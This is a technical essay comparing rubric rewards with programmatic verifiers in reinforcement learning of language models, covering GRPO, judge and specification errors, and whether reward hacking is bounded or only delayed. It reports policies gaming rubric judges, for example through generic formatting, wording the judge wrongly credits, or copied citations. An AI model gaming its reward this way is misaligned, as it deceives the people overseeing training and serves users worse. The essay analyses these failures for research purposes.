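# Rubric rewards compared with true verifiers: what they keep, what they lose, and whether exploitation is bounded or delayed

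## What a verifier checks and how a rubric reward is computed

A rubric reward is a score for training language models on tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. A second language model reads the answer and marks each criterion in a weighted list as met or not met. The score is the met criteria's share of the total weight. Researchers began training models this way in 2025, on tasks including medical and scientific questions. They wanted to extend a method that had worked well in mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubric-guided rewards now matter in large-scale training too.

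Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it gives every possible answer some probability, and each answer it writes is sampled from that distribution.

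### Verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer by a fixed standard. The simplest kind is an answer matcher. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, uses one for grade-school word problems. A script extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the answer key. For code, the verifier is a test suite, which runs the submitted program on prepared inputs and accepts it if the outputs are the expected ones.

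A proof checker is stricter than either. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines the resulting reward as 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it does not.

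Each of these programs checks something narrower than whether an answer is good. The matcher looks at one number, ignores the reasoning above it, and may reject "1/2" where the key has "0.5". The test suite covers only the inputs its author thought of. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that the Lean kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which doesn't guarantee that the statement encodes the intended problem. All three apply a standard that someone set before the policy wrote its answer, and persuasive prose has no effect on their verdicts.

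### Training with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is training in which the reward comes from a verifier. *Tulu 3* introduced the name. Its recipe starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, and puts a verification function in the learned model's place. A correct answer earns a constant, 10 in those runs, and any other answer earns 0. Training then maximises the average of

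reward(x, y) − β · KL(policy, starting policy)

over prompts x and answers y. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from its starting distribution, and β sets how steep the cost is. The training set held about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with answer keys, and half were instructions with constraints that a small program can test.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what other answers to the same prompt would have earned. If the policy already solves a problem nine times out of ten, one more correct answer is hardly news. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, 64 per question in the original experiments. Each gets a reward r, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

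Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the accepted answers and lowers the probability of those in the rejected answers. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy, and a KL penalty again limits its drift. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

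Only differences within the group count. Adding 0.2 to all eight rewards leaves the advantages as they were, and so does doubling them.

GRPO works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model. Gupta and Joshi credit the later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the combination of GRPO and verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a separate network to estimate the baseline that GRPO gets by averaging the group's rewards.

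### The rubric reward

Most of what people ask a language model has no answer key. Wolfe observes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the same properties that make RLVR reliable confine it to tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Training on other tasks requires another source of reward. One option is to ask a strong language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, and a rubric splits that single rating into parts.

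A criterion is one yes-or-no statement about an answer, with a weight. The rubric is the list of weighted criteria for a prompt, and the judge is the language model that decides whether the answer meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and vⱼ is the judge's verdict on it, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1.

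Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics from a reference answer, which produced 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Each criterion had a label that they converted to a number by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations that appears throughout this literature. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes these prompt-specific rubrics from a constitution, a set of general principles that applies to every prompt.

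Gunjal and colleagues also tried a second version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns a single rating. It scored somewhat better in their tests, but it gives no verdicts on individual criteria that could be checked separately, so the explicit sum is better for comparison with verifiers.

Many papers also call the judge a verifier, which can confuse newcomers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, describes rubric rewards as strongly dependent on the quality of "the verifier", meaning a language model that reads an answer. Much of the dispute is about whether such a judge should be called a verifier at all.

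### A worked example

In an invented example, a user writes, "My father is 62. His chest has felt tight for half an hour and his left arm aches. What should I do?" The rubric has five criteria with weights 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 12. The policy writes four answers, and the judge returns these verdicts.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
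| 2. Says that this may be a heart attack | 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Does not suggest driving him to hospital | 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| 4. Says to keep him seated and at rest | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5. Uses no unexplained medical terms | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Advantage | | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

Answer A meets the first, second and fourth criteria and earns (5 + 3 + 1)/12 = 0.75. The group's mean is 0.50 and its standard deviation about 0.177, so A's advantage is 0.25/0.177, or +1.41. Training makes answers like A more likely and answers like C less likely. (The exact size depends on how one computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes of GRPO in general; dividing by three instead of four inside the square root gives ±1.22.)

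B and D tie, which is worrying because only B tells the user to call an ambulance. D makes up the five points by naming the danger, not mentioning the car and writing plainly, so GRPO treats the two as equally good.

### Criteria that describe a fault

The third criterion concerns a fault the answer should avoid, and papers score such faults in more than one way. Gunjal and colleagues phrase every pitfall positively, as in the table, so that avoiding the fault earns the weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let a criterion describe the fault itself ("suggests driving him to hospital") and give it a negative weight, here −2. An answer that avoids the fault then earns the weight's absolute value, and they divide the total earned by the sum of the weights' absolute values. A's score is 9/12 under both methods.

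HealthBench's convention, which *RuACT* (2026) follows when it reports results on that benchmark, does change the score. A fault subtracts points, and the divisor is the total of the positive weights alone. A would score (5 + 3 + 1 − 2)/10 = 0.70, and an answer with only the fault would score −0.20. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, adjusts each score for the lowest one its rubric allows, partly because rewording positive criteria as negative ones would otherwise automatically lower the averages.

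The choice of scale matters much less for GRPO training than for reading benchmark tables. Under the HealthBench convention, the four answers score 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, the same as before. On any one prompt, the two scales differ only by an added constant and a multiplier, and GRPO's normalization removes both. This equivalence no longer holds if an implementation clips negative scores to zero.

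### Two ways for the score to go wrong

The rubric reward is a proxy reward, meaning the score that training raises rather than the quality the score stands for. In the broad sense, reward hacking occurs when the proxy goes up while true quality stalls or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to the policy from which training began, and it occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below that policy's. A policy whose quality climbs from 0.50 to 0.70 and then slips to 0.60 while its reward keeps rising has therefore hacked its reward in the broad sense but not under the *Correlated Proxies* definition, because it is still better than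 it was at the start.

A rubric reward can diverge from quality because the judge errs or because the rubric is flawed. A judge error is a wrong verdict on whether an answer meets a criterion. Suppose D contains the sentence "if it gets worse, consider emergency help", and the judge counts this as telling the user to call an ambulance now. This is a false positive, which gives an answer credit it hasn't earned. D's reward rises from 6/12 to 11/12, which raises the group's mean and changes the advantages to +0.58 for A, −0.41 for B, −1.40 for C and +1.24 for D. As a result, D, the answer that doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance, is now the one that training reinforces most. A false negative is the opposite error, which withholds credit an answer has earned.

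A specification error is a fault in the rubric itself, so it remains even when every verdict is right. The tie between B and D is arguably one, since the weights let three minor merits count as much as the one instruction that could save a life. Omissions are a more common worry. The rubric has no criterion for drug doses, so A could add a tenfold overdose of aspirin and still score 0.75. A blank response would score 3/12, the same as C, because it doesn't suggest going by car and uses no jargon.

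Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these errors. To find judge errors, they gave the same answers and rubrics to the training judge and to a panel of three stronger models from different developers, then looked for criteria that the training judge credited and the panel rejected. The panel is a reference judge, a stronger judge kept out of training and used to estimate true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a stronger reference rather than ground truth, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. To find specification errors, they had strong models compare answers once with the rubric and once without it.

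### Six properties and one question

An ideal verifier has six properties that make it attractive as a source of reward, and a rubric reward may have only some of them.

- Low variance: scoring the same answer twice gives the same reward, or nearly, so that differences within a group come from the answers.
- Partial credit: an answer that gets part of the task right earns more than one that gets nothing right. Most verifiers give none, and here the rubric starts with an advantage.
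- Inspectability: a person can trace a reward back to the particular checks that produced it.
- Soundness: there is a guarantee that the procedure does not accept wrong answers, whoever produced them and however they were chosen.
- A fixed ground truth: what counts as correct does not depend on who wrote the standard or on which model applies it.
- Accuracy that does not depend on the policy: the procedure errs no more often on answers from the trained model than on answers from the model before training.

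The last of these is easy to overlook because developers usually measure a judge's accuracy before training, on answers from a policy that has had no chance to adapt to it. The judge then usually stays fixed while the policy changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of the ordinary set-up, since a policy can learn to exploit a fixed, imperfect proxy. A judge that wrongly accepts "consider emergency help" at the first training step will still accept it at the ten-thousandth, and each time the phrase earns credit, the policy becomes more likely to write it.

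Whether exploitation is bounded or only delayed is an open question. It is bounded if the quality lost to reward hacking stays under a limit however long training runs. It is delayed if the loss arrives later, perhaps because the judge is better or the rubric longer, but has no such limit. For example, if true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 rises to 0.70 before hacking sets in, a bound of 0.05 means it never drops below 0.65. Without a bound, a better judge might move the turning point from step 200 to step 2,000, but quality would then fall to 0.50 and keep falling. A bound is informative only if it is less than 1, since no score on this scale can fall by more than that.

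A finite training run cannot by itself show whether exploitation is bounded or only delayed, because a quality curve that is still level at the last step is consistent with both. If exploitation is bounded, a developer who can accept the bound can train for as long as the budget lasts. If it is only delayed, the developer has to know when to stop, and can't tell from the reward because it will still be rising.

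## Three views of what a rubric reward is

Researchers who train on rubrics mostly agree on the formula for the reward but disagree about what it computes. Some see the reward as a verifier split into parts, and expect it to do for medical advice what RLVR did for mathematics (the verifier view). Others see it as another imperfect proxy, which leads to reward hacking if a policy optimises it hard enough (the proxy view). Still others agree that this happens with a fixed rubric, but think that revising the rubric during training can prevent it (the revision view).

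### The verifier view

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made the main case for turning rubric criteria into "structured verifiers". They place rubrics midway between a verifier's yes or no and the preference rankings from which reward models learn. One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Judging whether an answer is good advice takes a specialist, but a fairly weak model can check whether it recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, because the criterion already contains the specialist's knowledge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into its definition of a rubric, which requires criteria that can be checked independently and reproducibly.

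Gunjal and colleagues also argue that rubric rewards subsume RLVR, which they treat as the special case of a rubric with one essential criterion. If that criterion has weight 1, and its verdict is 1 when the answer matches the key and 0 when it doesn't, the rubric formula gives exactly the reward used in RLVR.

Their experiments won support for the view. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, and compared the result with training on a judge that rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The rubric-trained models showed relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both gains came from the version of the rubric reward that uses a single overall rating, and the remark about RLVR does not describe that version.

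The 7% result on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing than the 31% result on HealthBench because GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key. GPT-4o-mini scored the HealthBench answers and was also the judge during training, so some of the 31% could reflect that model's scoring biases.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer it was based on. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

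| What the judge works from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about eight points, and the two together add twelve. Splitting the judgment into criteria therefore helps even when the criteria aren't based on an expert answer. Rubrics also make the choice of judge matter less. Across judges of different sizes, the trained models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without, and rubrics helped most with the weakest judge.

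Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested the same idea against learned reward models. They showed a language model several answers of uneven quality to each of 130,000 user instructions and had it list the ways an answer could fail. A judge then scored each checklist item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores, and a small program also checked items that code can verify, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. They trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so the study is evidence about checklists as a source of preferences and only indirectly about GRPO.

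Of the methods compared, only checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers obey every constraint in an instruction, checklists raised the success rate from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training on two leading reward models lowered it to 69.5% and 70.4%. But one of those reward models did far better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8% against 36.2%). Both reward models were also generally better than checklists at picking the superior answer from a pair on RewardBench, the standard test of that skill. A reward can apparently be less accurate on a fixed set of answers and still be better to train on. This favours checklists here, but it also means that measuring a judge's accuracy before training isn't enough to establish the verifier view.

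Viswanathan and colleagues report favourable results, but they had to repair their criteria after training exposed a gap. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer when the user had asked for the answer itself. They suspected reward hacking and added the same requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly.

### What the remark about RLVR establishes

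The algebra in the remark is correct, but it proves very little. The same formula applies if the single criterion's verdict is a language model's reply to "Is this a good answer?", even though nothing has verified the answer. Gunjal and colleagues note that verdicts could also take values between 0 and 1, which would make a learned reward model, rescaled to that range, a one-criterion rubric. Because the formula covers proof checkers, reward models and a judge's general impression, fitting it doesn't show that any of them has a particular property.

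The guarantee in RLVR comes from how the single check works. Replacing the answer matcher with a language model removes that guarantee, even though the equation stays the same. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, distinguishes the rubric, which specifies the standard, from the term "LLM-as-a-judge", which specifies what applies it.

A mixed rubric can keep some of a true verifier's guarantee. If programs decide criteria that carry 70% of the weight and a judge decides the rest, the judge's mistakes can add at most 0.3 to the reward. That limit holds only if the programs alone decide their criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the program's result with the judge's score, so a text that failed the program's check could still earn up to half credit for that item. In Gunjal and colleagues' rubric training, the judge supplied the whole reward.

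True verifiers also make errors, so a defender of rubric rewards can fairly argue that the difference is one of degree. But false acceptances and false rejections affect training differently. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting bad answers, and a policy can learn to produce answers that are wrongly accepted. A matcher that wrongly rejects "1/2" slows learning but doesn't reward bad answers.

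### The proxy view

This view is older than rubric rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a policy optimises a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and validated smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

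The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants and the starting policy scores 0. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7 and the gain disappears at 7.4. Lowering b to 0.4 moves these points to 4.5 and 12.2 and raises the peak from 1.4 to 1.8.

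A better proxy therefore raises the peak and delays the decline. For any positive b, however, the curve eventually falls without limit, so exploitation is delayed rather than bounded. But the curve is a fit, which Gao and colleagues could check only over the range they trained in. They also found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not measurably improve quality at a given distance from the starting policy.

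Random error alone would not produce such a curve, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both with a bell-shaped distribution. Among answers with a given proxy score, expected quality then rises by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

for each extra point of proxy. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but it never reverses. The observed fall means that the noise has some less convenient form or, more worryingly, that the proxy gives high scores to answers that are actually worse.

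*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to rubrics by writing the judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. The bias is whatever the judge favours for bad reasons, such as length, flattery or self-praise. The paper defines hacking as a rise in the average bias in a policy's favour while its average true reward stalls or falls. A rubric tells the judge what to look for but, on this account, does not remove all of the bias.

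Explicit criteria can even make shortcuts earn more reward. *Rubric Dropout* points to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across thousands of prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary gets that credit each time, whatever the content. Mahmoud and colleagues, who also class rubric rewards as proxies, note that earlier RLVR experiments produced substantial gains even from spurious rewards. If so, better benchmark scores after training, including the 31%, are weak evidence that the reward was accurate.

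The 2026 experiments support the proxy view, at least for weak judges. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* report that quality stalled or fell while the training judge's score rose. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in the judge and reproduced this divergence in six of eight settings.

### The revision view

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, accept that every reward is somewhat wrong and ask where the errors do most harm. Training with a KL penalty of strength β pushes the policy toward giving each answer a probability proportional to

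(starting probability) × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gains a factor of e^4, or about 55, over one that scores 0.5. Mistakes among the highest-scoring answers therefore matter most, while confusing bad answers with terrible ones does little damage. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues refined their rubrics before training by comparing excellent answers from stronger models. Quality then held up for longer. They describe the effect as "delaying the onset" of the decline and don't claim to have ended it.

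Holders of the revision view go further and change the rubric while the policy trains. They argue that no one can list in advance every fault a policy will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, and both get full marks. Only someone who has seen both answers would think of a criterion to separate them. Rezaei and colleagues have a model compare answers from the current policy with those from an earlier one and turn the differences into new criteria.

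They support this with a bound. Assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the rubric contains some and omits the rest. The update that training makes and the update it should make then differ by at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the omitted criteria)

where the first factor measures how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to its parameters. The reasoning is short, since each omitted criterion can distort the reward by no more than its own weight. Adding the right criteria shrinks the second factor.

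The bound uses the same verdicts for the listed criteria in the true reward as in the rubric reward. This in effect assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about them, so the bound covers specification errors but not judge errors. It also limits only the error of a single update, and small errors in a constant direction can add up over thousands of steps. Rezaei and colleagues present their method as a way to tighten the bound, and they do not promise that it will recover the full list of criteria.

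A revised rubric also needs a source of knowledge beyond the policy's own. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search the web and write long reports. The model that writes the criteria has access to retrieved documents and to several competing answers side by side, advantages the policy lacks while writing a single answer. The criteria writer can also penalise tricks as they appear, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores.

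Revising a rubric can help even without hacking, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. A criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, contributes nothing. *EvoRubrics* (2026) emphasises the start of training, when a strict rubric may give every answer a low score. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) emphasises the later stages, when good answers all satisfy broad criteria such as clarity. More recently, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) extends this criticism of fixed rubrics to the models that write them, which also usually stay fixed while the policy changes.

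Restoring differences between answers' scores is easier than making sure the better answers score higher. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* values a criterion by p(1 − p), where p is the share of current answers that meet it. This value is highest when half the answers meet the criterion. But reversing every verdict leaves p(1 − p) unchanged, so a criterion that rewards the worse half gets the same value as one that rewards the better half. The method therefore also needs a set of answers that someone has already ranked. That seems to me the weakest point in the revision view, because a rubric that keeps changing still depends on an outside standard that the policy cannot influence.

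### Where the views part

Many of the same people appear under all three headings. Yunzhong He of Scale AI co-authored Gunjal and colleagues' paper, *Chasing the Tail*, the study by Rezaei and colleagues, and both Scale AI papers on hacking (Mahmoud and colleagues' study and *Rubric Dropout*). Bing Liu worked on three of these five. Gunjal and Rezaei, who led papers for the verifier and revision views, both joined Mahmoud's study of how rubrics fail. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be. But their findings of hacking are more credible because researchers who had promoted rubric rewards had little reason to look for evidence against them.

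The views can overlap because they conflict only in places. Someone can think that criteria improve on a single overall rating, that a fixed list of criteria is exploitable, and that revising the list helps. The views differ on how much of a verifier's reliability a rubric reward retains, and each implies different answers to seven questions.

| Question | Verifier view | Proxy view | Revision view |
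|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same answer get nearly the same score each time? | Yes, because each criterion is narrow | Perhaps, but a repeatable error is easier to exploit | Yes under one rubric, though the rubric changes |
| Does partial credit lead to better answers? | Yes, each criterion met is progress | It also pays for cheap points | Only while criteria separate current answers |
| Can a person see what earned the reward? | Yes, criterion by criterion | Yes, but not what the list omits | Yes, and can correct the list |
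| Is there a guarantee against accepting wrong answers? | Close to one, if criteria are concrete | No, a language model still decides | No, but revision can remove errors |
| Is there a fixed ground truth? | Expert knowledge in the rubric supplies it | No, the rubric only stands in for quality | The rubric should move, with an outside anchor |
| Is the judge equally accurate before and after training? | Roughly, if the criteria are clear | No, training favours answers it misjudges | Not on old criteria, so new ones are necessary |
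| Does exploitation have a limit? | Yes, if the checks are reliable | No, a better proxy only delays it | Yes, if revision keeps pace with the policy |

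## Noise and partial credit in the training signal

Rubrics improve the training signal in two ways, though by less than their supporters expect. Averaging many narrow verdicts gives a steadier score than one overall rating, but it removes only the errors that vary independently between criteria. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no answer is fully right, though it also lets minor merits make up for a serious fault.

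### The variance of an average verdict

Suppose a judge checks K equally weighted criteria on one answer, and its verdicts vary from run to run. Each verdict has variance s². Any two verdicts have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the sum consists of K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so

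variance of the average = s²[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

A verdict that comes out "yes" in nine runs out of ten has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If ten such verdicts err independently, their average has variance 0.009 and a standard deviation of about 0.095. If their errors are correlated with ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.0495 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so most of the benefit of averaging is lost. Adding criteria would hardly help, because the variance approaches ρs² as K grows, and even a thousand criteria would leave a standard deviation of 0.21.

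The same formula gives an effective number of verdicts, K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]. Averaging ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Unequal weights also lower the effective number. In the chest-pain example, with weights of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, independent errors would leave a variance of s²(25 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1)/12², or 0.28s², which is what 3.6 equally weighted criteria would give, instead of five.

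Averaging doesn't remove an error that always points the same way. If each verdict is too high by b on average, then the average of any K verdicts is also too high by b. The expected squared error is b² plus the variance above, and averaging shrinks only the variance. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each checklist item, which reduces the random variation in one judge's scores but doesn't change its preferences. GRPO cancels a bias that raises every answer in a group equally, but not a bias toward some answers over others, which a policy may learn to trigger.

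### How consistent judges are

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates four problems that people often group together as unreliability: random changes between runs, systematic bias, sensitivity to prompt wording, and disagreement between judges. Random changes are the smallest problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how consistently judges repeat their own choices between two answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, scored 0.96 on one benchmark and 0.90 on another. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable judge on the first benchmark, at 0.99. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice on 19% of the items in that benchmark and 37% in the other.

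Those percentages don't carry over to rubric criteria, because answer order can't affect a judge that sees one answer at a time. But a judge of either kind can give the same wrong verdict nearly every time, and a repeatability test would not show that the verdict is wrong.

Verdicts on different criteria can be correlated without any judging error, because good answers meet more criteria than bad ones. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a benchmark with five rubric criteria, the least related pair had a correlation of 0.45 over 210 attempts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that infers one underlying ability from many test items, and reports that a single quality score per answer accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between criterion verdicts. A rubric with many criteria may therefore measure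 few separate things.

The other reason is that a judge's general impression influences verdicts that should be separate. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it is closer to the ρ in the formula. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay marking as the correlation between trait scores that remains after a statistical model accounts for essay quality. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other. The human raters had more, at 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. If yes-or-no verdicts behaved like these trait scores, ten criteria would still usefully reduce noise, but only as much as 3.7 independent criteria at the judges' lower value and 2.3 at the higher.

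The same formula limits what a panel of several judges can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the strongest judges from different providers, so using several providers doesn't solve the problem. Errors were much less correlated between strong and open-weight judges (0.07), and adding five open-weight judges to six strong ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 votes to 3.8. If the 0.42 applies to the three strong models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference judge, that panel was worth about 1.6 votes.

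Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave identical rubric criteria to three language-model judges and two "decision models", classifiers that return probabilities without writing text. They compared the verdicts with human labels on about 5,000 answer–criterion pairs. Although the two kinds of model work differently, the language-model judges repeated one decision model's most confident errors 96% of the time, where independent errors would have matched 50% of the time. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people.

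### Do rubrics make the choice of judge matter less?

Gunjal and colleagues found a narrower range of scores across judges with rubrics, which is the best-known evidence that rubrics make the training signal more stable. The results for individual judges make that evidence look weaker.

| Judge used in training | Score without rubrics | Score with rubrics | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
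| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

Rubrics helped with every judge, which is the more solid result. The claim about consistency rests almost entirely on the smallest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct. Across all judges, the scores span 3.4 points without rubrics and 2.9 with them. Excluding Qwen-7B-Instruct, the span is 0.5 points without rubrics and still 2.9 with them, so the comparison reverses. The experiment also doesn't test averaging, because these runs used the single-rating version of the reward.

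A separate test supports the idea that rubrics especially help weak judges. Gunjal and colleagues paired about 3,000 physician-approved answers with deliberately worsened copies and counted how often each judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and the smallest judges improved most. This suggests that the gain comes more from telling the judge what to look for than from cancelling errors.

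### Noise in grading and spread between answers

A judge's repeated grades of the same answer should vary little, but GRPO needs rewards to vary between different answers to a prompt. If grading noise is independent of answer quality, the reward variance within a group is the variance from real differences in quality plus the variance from noise.

The rewards for the four chest-pain answers had a standard deviation of 0.177. If that spread entirely reflects real differences between the answers, those differences would account for 78% of the observed variance after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.095, and 39% if the noise were 0.22.

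GRPO treats noise and partial credit the same way, and its normalization amplifies small noise. If six equally good answers score 0.70 and two others, no better, score 0.71 by luck, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. Two correct answers and six wrong ones would get the same advantages if a proof checker scored them. Several papers measure how informative a reward is by the share of groups with any spread in scores, and this measure therefore counts noise as information.

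How much does random noise hurt? Gupta and Joshi describe a simple model for rewards of 0 and 1. If a judge accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects its mistakes, the average gap in reward between right and wrong shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − r

With 10% errors in each direction, J is 0.8, so the signal is weaker but still in the right direction. It disappears at J = 0 and reverses below that. Experiments in mathematics and code mostly agree. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, flipping the rewards of whole groups did little harm at rates up to 15%, while flipping those of 10% of individual answers caused a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors that separate answers within a group seem to do more harm,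 as one would expect from an algorithm that compares answers within groups. Developers can thus often compensate for random noise in a rubric reward with more training, but low variance does not protect against systematic errors.

### When every answer fails

All-or-nothing rewards have the opposite weakness, in that they often produce no spread. Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and writes G independent answers. The chance that they all fare alike is

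(1 − p)^G + p^G
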